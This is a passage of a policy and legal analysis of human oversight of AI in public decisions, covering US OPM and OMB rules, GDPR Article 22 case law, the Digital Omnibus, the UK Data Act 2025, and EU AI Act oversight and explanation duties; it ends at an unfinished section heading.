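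OPM's conditions also leave some doubt about how much the official must read. OPM expects the official to consider the "entirety of the package", but it also asks agencies to establish the AI's accuracy by sampling, so that officials can rely on it. A manager might take that as permission to read a few files and trust the AI on the rest. OPM is even less strict about scores and rankings. An official may certify them after reviewing, even "in summary form", how the AI derived them, if each score can be traced to the hiring criteria and the applicant's answers.

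### Does the test reward review or paperwork?

In principle, OPM's reading gives agencies a good reason to review AI output properly. An agency whose officials examine the evidence avoids much of the testing and documentation it would otherwise have to do. These extra safeguards also matter less when a competent person has already checked each application.

Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the guidance was generally a step forward because it gave agencies clear instructions.

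But Anex-Ries also objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards. Even a careful official sees the AI's summary before forming a view, and people tend to favor a machine's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. The 2024 memo directed agencies to train their staff to resist this tendency, called automation bias. The 2025 memo requires no training or monitoring for exempt tools.

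Describing independent review also takes much less time than doing it. At ten minutes per application, the careful official would need more than 33 hours for the 200 files, while her colleague could approve the list in half an hour. OPM supplies a form with a space for the review steps and a box to tick if the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency can complete the form before anyone has screened an applicant, and an AI can write the individual reasons later, with citations to the right pages. Short-staffed agencies will feel the most pressure to document reviews they haven't done. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who said his department no longer had the resources for such review.

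Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would prefer a test based on whether AI is part of the decision-making process. She told FedScoop that this is much easier to tell than whether AI is a principal basis for the decision, which can be very hard. Her test would give agencies less room to avoid the rules by understating AI's role in their paperwork. But it would also cover a search tool that helps an official find a tax return, and agencies might then spend their limited time testing harmless software.

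OPM's test seems better targeted because it depends on whether a person has judged the evidence. Its weakness is that this is hard to prove. OPM requires agencies to keep each hiring action auditable, but it does not tell them to measure how long officials spend on a file or how often they disagree with the AI. A hospital could easily check whether an official is judging the evidence by adding a few deliberately wrong rejections to a batch. If the official approved them all, the hospital would know that its finding was wrong, and it could correct the planted errors before notifying applicants.

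### What agencies had done by the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the seven practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The consolidated inventory for 2025, published later that month, lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. About half of the listed uses were in operation or in trials, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

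GovExec puts the growth in reported AI uses since 2024 at 105% and Brookings at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects.

The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses at all stages, almost half of the government's total. FedScoop reports that by the deadline, the department had filled in the compliance fields for the 90 in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to development. This suggests that a large agency could meet the deadline, at least in its reporting.

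Other agencies' compliance was less complete. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review had not been completed and monitoring rules were still being developed. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop checked.

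Some agencies reduced the work of meeting the requirements by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA did it for a records management system. These changes may well be reasonable, because an office assistant or filing system is seldom the basis for a decision about someone's rights. The EPA's one remaining high-impact tool in operation still did not meet every requirement.

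Brookings found more worrying cases when it matched over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept the high-risk label on 175 uses, or 85% of those that had carried it, but removed it from 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including a system that helps FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That explanation is hard to accept for a sorting tool, because an agent may never get to independently judge a threat that the AI ranks last.

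Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have applied safeguards without reporting them, and some had updated their own inventories by then, but outsiders have little other evidence to judge by.

DHS updated its inventory in July, months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. The department had generally filled in the safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses, and it raised the classification of an airport screening tool. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travelers without explanation and deleted the safeguard information it had already published.

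Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license-plate tool back to "pilot" status, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress". The pilot exemption is meant for small trials, and it would lose its purpose if an agency could apply it to a working system that had missed the deadline.

ICE also had an AI résumé screener. It labeled the tool high-impact, began using it in January 2026 and had retired it by July. The inventory thus includes one real case similar to the hospital example, but ICE retired the tool before OPM published its more permissive reading of the rules.

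Criticism of DHS had not eased by October. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### Who can enforce the rules?

The corpsman could not sue the hospital for skipping a test that the memo requires. OMB states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and OPM's hiring memo has a similar disclaimer. A person with a valid claim under the Administrative Procedure Act might cite a missing test as evidence that the agency considered its decision poorly, but the court would be enforcing the act, not the memo.

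Enforcement therefore falls mostly to the executive branch. OMB can ask agencies for their records, and an agency must stop using a tool that does not comply, but the memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using it. In the same memo, OMB also tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, and each chief AI officer must promote AI as well as oversee its risks. Combining these duties can produce practical rules, because the people who write them want the tools to work, but it also means that nobody with direct control over a tool has safety as their only job.

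Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law, so a President cannot simply cancel it. The seven practices are less protected because OMB created them by memo and can replace them the same way, as it did in 2025.

Outside checks come mainly from Congress, the inspectors general, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The Small Business Administration (SBA) identified no high-impact uses when it compiled its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general disagreed in September. The SBA had hired the data company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans but left the pilot out of its inventory. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

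The inspector general has the stronger argument, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses expressly includes detecting fraud in government services. Managers could have tried to rely on the exemption for pilots, but they would have needed a certificate from the chief AI officer. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact AI. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and the SBA had already announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

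## When does European data protection law accept that a person made the decision?

The White House rules gave the former Navy corpsman no right to sue, but an applicant in the European Union would have more legal protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies and most public bodies use personal data since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can avoid the article by having a person make the decision, so regulators and courts have had to work out what that person must do.

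### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies to a decision about an individual that is "based solely on automated processing" and that has a legal effect or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone housing benefit has a legal effect. Being rejected for a job by an online system with no person involved is one of the regulation's examples of a similarly significant effect. Article 22 does not cover general rules, such as air-quality limits, and most police work comes under a separate directive.

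A solely automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or an EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need such a law, because a benefits claimant has no contract with the state and is in a poor position to refuse consent. Germany's law permitting automated notices is an example. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data in a disability claim, the agency also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

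When an organization relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 does not expressly give people the same rights when a law authorizes the automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed that gap in 2023, when it said that such a law must provide at least these three rights.

Article 22 therefore does not reserve any class of decisions for people. A parliament can let a computer decide every housing benefit claim in the country if a person reviews the cases that claimants contest. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year and receives 3,000 objections would need only enough reviewers for the 3,000. No person would review the other 97,000 claims, including those from claimants who had a good case and didn't know it.

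An agency without an authorizing law has to keep a person in the decision itself.

### Authority and competence

The main official account of what that person must do is in guidelines that the EU's national data protection regulators issued together in 2018. Their successor body, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines. Under them, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply a machine's results without really influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

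This comes close to requiring independent review, and it would exclude most nominal sign-off. The competence test also goes further than the training duties in New York's repealed law and the White House memo, which concern the software, because a person probably can't be competent to change a benefits decision without knowing benefits law. Under the guidelines, organizations should also record in the system's impact assessment how much people are involved and at what stage, which is information American courts seldom see.

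Guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case against Uber in April 2023. The company had cut off drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases before anyone lost access, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had given little evidence of the reviewers' qualifications or of what they had done, and concluded that their involvement had been little more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a later €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

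Uber lost largely because the GDPR requires organizations to demonstrate that they comply, so a vague account of human review counts against the organization. An American agency in the same position would benefit from the presumption of regularity.

### When a score is already the decision

Sometimes one organization runs the machine and another employs the person. A German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

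In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the credit agency could explain it but would have no duty to.

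The Court relied on the German judge's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The US Supreme Court declined to draw a conclusion from similar evidence in the case about phone charges. Although the two courts were applying different laws to different questions, an agency whose staff nearly always agree with its software has more reason to worry about that pattern in Europe than in the United States.

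Austria has tested the same idea on a public agency. Its employment service developed a system to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work from facts such as their age, sex, education, health and work history. The system put people in the top group if they had at least a 66% chance of finding three months' work within seven months. It put them in the bottom group if they had less than a 25% chance of finding six months' work within two years. The service planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group, where it expected the money to help most, and to send the bottom group to cheaper counseling. Counselors could move a person to another group.

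Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, partly because it feared that counselors would simply adopt the results. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that counselors had the final say. In December 2023, two weeks after the *SCHUFA* ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that a counselor's final say was not enough to keep the system outside Article 22. The lower court had to find out how far the score determined which group a jobseeker was put in, and therefore what help they got.

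This ruling probably matters more to public agencies than *SCHUFA* does. The Austrian court applied the test even though the employment service both calculated the score and employed the counselors, so there was no gap in legal protection between two organizations to close. If other courts follow the ruling, an agency will not be able to rely on a manual that gives its staff the final decision, and will need to know how they use that power.

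The authority could also stop the system before it had harmed anyone, which no court in the American cases did. It could not have fined the employment service, though, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, and Austria has exempted them.

### A caseworker who follows the score 99 times in 100

In a hypothetical case, a hairdresser who rents a chair in a salon applies to her city for help with the rent. Her income changes from month to month. The city's software scores each application for the risk that the applicant has understated her income and recommends refusal above a certain score. It recommends refusing hers. A caseworker signs every decision, and last year he followed the recommendation in 990 of 1,000 cases. No law authorizes the city to automate these decisions.

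His override rate of 1% would give a regulator a good reason to look further, but the answer would depend on how he works.

Suppose the caseworker reads the application, the bank statements and the lease, and writes down a provisional answer before he opens the score. He knows the benefit rules and can grant the claim without asking anyone. He overrides the software in the ten cases where the documents contradict it. These would be human decisions under the regulators' guidelines, even at a 1% override rate, because he has the authority and competence to decide and has looked at the evidence. He would also not be drawing strongly on the score, since he usually reaches the same answer without it.

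Now suppose he works from a list of scores and spends a minute on each. He can't see why the software marked the hairdresser as a risk. He would need a written justification and his manager's approval to grant her claim, but he can refuse it with one click. All ten times he departed from the software's result, the applicant had already phoned to complain. The city would very likely lose this case. Its caseworker has some formal authority, but the procedure discourages him from using it, and he has not considered the evidence. The ten corrections don't help the city much, because they show a person reviewing decisions after the machine had made them.

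Many real offices probably fall somewhere in between. The caseworker might spend 15 minutes on the file, know the rules well and be free to disagree, but see the score first and defer to it whenever he has doubts. Under the guidelines, his involvement could well be meaningful. Under the *SCHUFA* test, the score itself could still be a decision, because he draws strongly on it. The Court of Justice has not said how the two tests relate in such a case. The Austrian ruling suggests that the score's actual influence would matter most.

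The city could measure that influence by hiding the score for a random sample of applications. If the caseworker, without seeing the score, grants a third of the claims that the software would refuse, but grants almost none when he can see it, the score is changing his decisions. Those decisions might be better, but accuracy is not the test under Article 22. The experiment would cost very little, and a city could offer few better kinds of evidence on whether his involvement was meaningful.

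If the decisions are solely automated, the city has to change how the caseworker works, stop using the score this way, or get a law passed that allows them. With such a law, it could drop the caseworker's signature and keep a smaller team to handle objections. The hairdresser might then be better off than with a caseworker who signs without reading, because she would have a clear right to have a person look at her bank statements.

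### What she can find out about the score

The GDPR also requires an organization to tell people when it makes solely automated decisions about them, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had used an automated check and found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and the dispute lasted years.

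The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

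For the hairdresser, a useful explanation might be that the software treats irregular deposits as a sign of hidden income, and that it would have recommended approval if the same amount had arrived in equal monthly payments. She could then use her salon accounts to respond. The ruling should also give the city a reason to understand the software it buys, because it cannot pass on information that it cannot get from its vendor. The White House rules give American claimants nothing comparable.

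But the GDPR guarantees this explanation only when the decision is solely automated. If the city says its caseworker made the decision, it can also argue that it doesn't have to explain the software's logic to her. She can still ask for the personal data the city holds about her, which should include the score, and she can complain to the regulator, which can demand the rest. But she would first have to suspect that the caseworker who signed her letter had very little to do with the decision.

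### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists the exceptions. The Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), begins instead with the rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of three conditions holds. The conditions match today's exceptions, except that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

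Critics objected to both changes. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban that the Commission wants to abandon. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Beyond Simplification* that the new contract test would be circular, because a company could design its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that automation was necessary. EDRi also fears that human intervention would become a formality, because reviewers often become involved late, with little time, information or power to change the result.

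The circularity argument is a good one, but the contract exception would be almost useless if "necessary" meant that no person could make the decision, since a person can make nearly any decision given enough time. The Commission had a real problem to solve, although its solution removes most of the pressure to look for a less automated alternative. EDRi's point about human intervention is weaker as an objection to this proposal, because rushed and badly informed reviewers are already a problem under the present law. The Commission proposed replacing only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, and the right to demand a human reviewer is in the third.

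Most public agencies would notice little immediate difference, because they rely on the exception for authorizing laws, which the Commission left unchanged. The contract test could matter when an agency hires staff or rents out public housing. A change from a ban to a permission might also influence judges in doubtful cases. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which supported its broad reading of what counts as a decision.

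The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the whole proposed change in its draft of February 2026, a deletion that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. In April, the Council's presidency brought back a milder version. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the new draft, says that it "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The three exceptions would keep their present wording. The more permissive reading of the contract exception would move to a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create rules. A Council of the EU (2026) draft from May took the same approach. Its recital restated the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but added that a contract could justify such a decision even where automation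 was not the only way to make it.

The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on October 7 but settled the Council's negotiating position on October 21 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). By then, most of the argument was about cookies, trade secrets and the use of personal data to train AI. White's account of the deal, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions no further change to Article 22.

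None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl reports that it should do so in February 2027. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and their positions were still far apart in early October. In November, Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, said that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the 2018 version of Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling continue to apply.

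### The British version

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. It kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. The law now generally permits solely automated decisions, including significant ones, if the organization provides safeguards. The organization must tell people about the decision and allow them to respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

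The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. If the hairdresser lived in Leeds, data protection law would no longer require the council to have a statute authorizing it to let software refuse her claim. The council would separately still need the legal power to decide housing claims that way. If she claimed on the basis of a disability, the software would be using health data, and the council would need her explicit consent or a legal basis that served a substantial public interest.

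The British act puts the test for human involvement in the statute, while the EU has left it to guidelines and judges. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. The test should therefore cover decisions made by a caseworker who just clicks through a list of scores. It also directs attention to the question the Court of Justice considered in *SCHUFA*. British courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it.

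The act does not mention authority, competence or reading the file. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations describing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could require the caseworker to open the bank statements before he signs. They could also allow a quick check of the score to count, and the hairdresser would then lose the safeguards for solely automated decisions even though no person had looked at her claim.

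## What does the EU AI Act ask of the person who oversees a system?

The EU's AI Act requires the person who oversees a system to be competent, but it does not define what they must be competent at. Britain's new statute does not specify whether the person who reviews an automated decision has to be competent. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, took effect in stages from August 2024. Much like older EU laws on lifts or medical devices, it sets requirements that AI systems have to meet before anyone sells or uses them. Most duties fall on the provider, the body that develops a system, and a shorter list falls on the deployer, the body that uses it. A city that buys benefits software is a deployer, while a ministry that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

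Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person really made a particular decision, whereas the AI Act's oversight rules apply to the system whether an official or the software makes the final decision.

### Which agency uses are high-risk

The oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. For agencies, that mostly means the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The act's recitals mention housing assistance and support after the loss of a job. The software that scored the hairdresser's application for rent assistance would therefore count as high-risk, and a European version of Nevada's appeals tool very probably would too.

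| Area | High-risk uses include | Outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Judging eligibility; granting or reclaiming a benefit | Choosing which caseworker gets an application |
| Migration | Helping to examine asylum, visa and residence claims; assessing the risk a traveler poses | Checking that a travel document is genuine |
| Policing | Assessing evidence; predicting whether a person will reoffend | Administrative proceedings at tax and customs offices |
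| Justice | Helping a judge to research the facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Removing names from judgments |

The benefits exception comes from *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples. The Commission reasons that a system does not evaluate applicants if it only recommends who should assess their applications. Annex III does not mention writing regulations, so a ministry could have AI draft its limit on fine particles without any of these duties, even though few official decisions involve more discretion than setting that limit.

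The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the classification depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and sales material. A company that markets a chatbot as suitable for almost anything cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in one line of its terms of service. But if the company consistently rules out benefits decisions and a city uses the chatbot for them anyway, the city becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The city could find those duties almost impossible to fulfill, because the company would not have to hand over its technical documentation.

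### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk label. Article 6(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or "perform a preparatory task" for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the provider of the hairdresser's risk score could not use the exemption.

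Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose an asylum office buys a tool that condenses the transcript of a three-hour interview into two pages, with no score or recommendation, and the vendor classifies it as preparatory. One applicant described two arrests, but the summary includes only one. A caseworker who uses the summary as an index to the transcript will find the second arrest, but one who reads only the summary will assess a weaker claim than the applicant made. In that case, the tool will have affected the outcome as much as a bad score would. Both caseworkers have the same product and instructions, and the vendor classified the tool before either of them used it.

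The vendor has a strong incentive to label its system preparatory, because the exemption lets it avoid the design rules for high-risk systems and lets its customers avoid the duties to appoint a competent overseer and inform the people affected. It could even delete the recommendation from a tool that recommends refusals and leave a list of "points to check" that leads staff to the same result.

In its draft, the Commission tries to limit this. According to LexBlog, a legal commentary site, the Commission treats the four conditions as the only routes to exemption and interprets each one narrowly. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reports that the exemption would not apply to part of a larger system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. That should stop vendors from splitting a decision tool into harmless-looking parts.

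Another law firm, Freshfields, says that under the draft, human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The US Office of Personnel Management does nearly the opposite, letting careful review by an official take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category. The European rule seems safer because it does not rely on a promise that busy staff will review carefully. But Freshfields adds that human involvement may still help a provider argue that its system is only preparatory, so the draft shares some of the American reasoning. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

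A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration, but the amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), kept it and removed two items from the entry, including the short summary of why the system is not high-risk. National authorities can still request the full assessment, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The public will see which of the four conditions the provider relied on, but not its reasons. For asylum and police systems, the public will see nothing, because those entries go into a closed part of the database.

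### Article 14, clause by clause

If the system is high-risk, Article 14 applies. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs.

The first requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The second states that oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. It covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as proper use. Such misuse probably includes a tired caseworker approving a list of scores without opening the files.

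The third paragraph of Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in where this is technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the hairdresser's city, the provider could design the software to hide its score until the caseworker had recorded a provisional answer, or it could instruct the city to have a second caseworker decide one file in 50 from scratch. Article 14 does not specify how demanding the measures have to be.

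The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. The city's caseworker would need to know, for example, if the software handles irregular incomes badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly, such as what a risk score of 80 means and how often people with that score turn out to be honest.
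- Decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These are all abilities, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use them. The provider would still have complied if a caseworker approved every recommendation without reading it. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to look at each decision. If the GDPR and national law allowed it, one overseer watching the error rates could be enough, and the same might be true under the White House memo.

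The fifth paragraph is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified it, so the second person cannot just countersign the first one's answer. This is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring independent review. However, EU or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and agencies in these areas are the most likely to use the technology.

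Under Article 26(10), police searching recorded footage also may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because the system found a match. The two-person exception does not affect this rule.

### Competent at what?

Article 14 mainly binds the company that makes the system. The agency's duty is in paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers such as the agency to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Authority" should mean that the hairdresser's caseworker no longer needs his manager's approval to grant her claim. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file. But paragraph 3 leaves the agency free to organize its own resources, so the act sets no minimum number of staff or amount of review time.

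The act does not define competence. On a narrow reading, an overseer needs to be good at operating the tool, which means knowing its limits, reading its output and recognizing automation bias. A recital supports this reading because it singles out "AI literacy." On a broader reading, the overseer must also be able to do the underlying work, such as assessing a self-employed person's income without a score.

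The broader reading fits the text better. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to notice unexpected results and know when to reject them. Someone who has never assessed an irregular income could memorize the manual and still miss the software's mistake about the hairdresser. The rule on biometric matches uses the same words, "competence, training and authority", for people whose task is to compare faces, which is a different skill from running the software. Article 26 also lists training separately from competence, so competence presumably means more than training.

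Even so, the act requires only the necessary competence, which depends on the job the agency gives the overseer. Someone who decides each claim needs to know benefits law, while someone who monitors the error rate across 100,000 claims may need statistics more. An agency could therefore reduce the expertise it has to provide by asking its overseers to do less. The overseer also doesn't have to be on the agency's staff.

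Official guidance has not yet resolved this. The Commission's May draft covers only classification and leaves the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The July 2026 regulation should help, because it added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. European standards bodies are also preparing technical standards, but these are less likely to help. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the design requirements, including Article 14. That presumption does not cover the agency's duty to find a competent person, which is in a different part of the act.

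The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (EDPS, 2025). This suggests that the person needs to know how to make such decisions, because it is hard to evaluate them otherwise. But the definition does not interpret Article 26, and a court could ignore it.

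The same amending law also weakened the more general duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy. They now only have to "support the development" of it, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the old duty was too burdensome, especially for small firms. Article 26(2) did not change, so an overseer of a high-risk system must still be competent, but a city has less reason to train everyone else who uses AI.

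Many organizations would struggle to comply even under the narrow reading. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reports that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights.

### What the claimant can ask

The AI Act gives the hairdresser two things that the White House rules do not. Under Article 26(11), the city must tell her if it uses a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about her. She can then use Article 86 to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that significantly affect people in ways they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

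Article 86 applies when the city decides "on the basis of" the system's output, even if a caseworker took the final decision. It therefore fills much of the gap that the GDPR leaves when a person is involved in the decision. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, the new right is likely to have limited practical impact because it remains "in the shadow" of the GDPR's. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, but that leaves the decisions that an official signed after seeing a score, which are probably most AI-assisted decisions in government.

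A bigger weakness is that a truthful explanation may reveal very little about the official's review. "The software indicated a risk, and a caseworker took this into account" could describe a careful review or a ten-second one. The system's logs might show which it was, if they record when the caseworker opened the file. Agencies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but Article 86 does not entitle the hairdresser to see them. If the vendor has successfully classified its system as preparatory, she has no right to the notice or the explanation either.

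### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026. The July regulation postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

| System | Date the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| New high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
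| Listed systems for public authorities, on the market or in use before December 2, 2027 | After a significant design change, and by August 2, 2030, at the latest |
| Parts of the EU's large border, visa and police databases, on the market or in use before August 2, 2027 | December 31, 2030 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the act will take full effect in 2028. That is correct for new systems, but a benefits claimant could still face an older system that doesn't have to comply until 2030. The July regulation also moved the cutoff date for counting as an older system, which had been August 2, 2026. A city that introduces scoring software in 2027 can therefore wait until 2030 to appoint a competent overseer, as long as nobody significantly changes the software's design.

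The grace period also covers later copies of the same system. If a vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, another city can buy an identical one in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. This spares vendors from redesigning a product halfway through its life, but it rewards vendors and agencies that move before the deadline. Frequent updates could end the grace period early if they amount to a significant design change, but the act does not specify whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as one.

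The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers three sections of the act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face the right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is in the postponed part. An agency would therefore have a good argument that nobody can use the right before December 2027. In the meantime, claimants depend mainly on the GDPR and their national law.

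### Objections to Article 14

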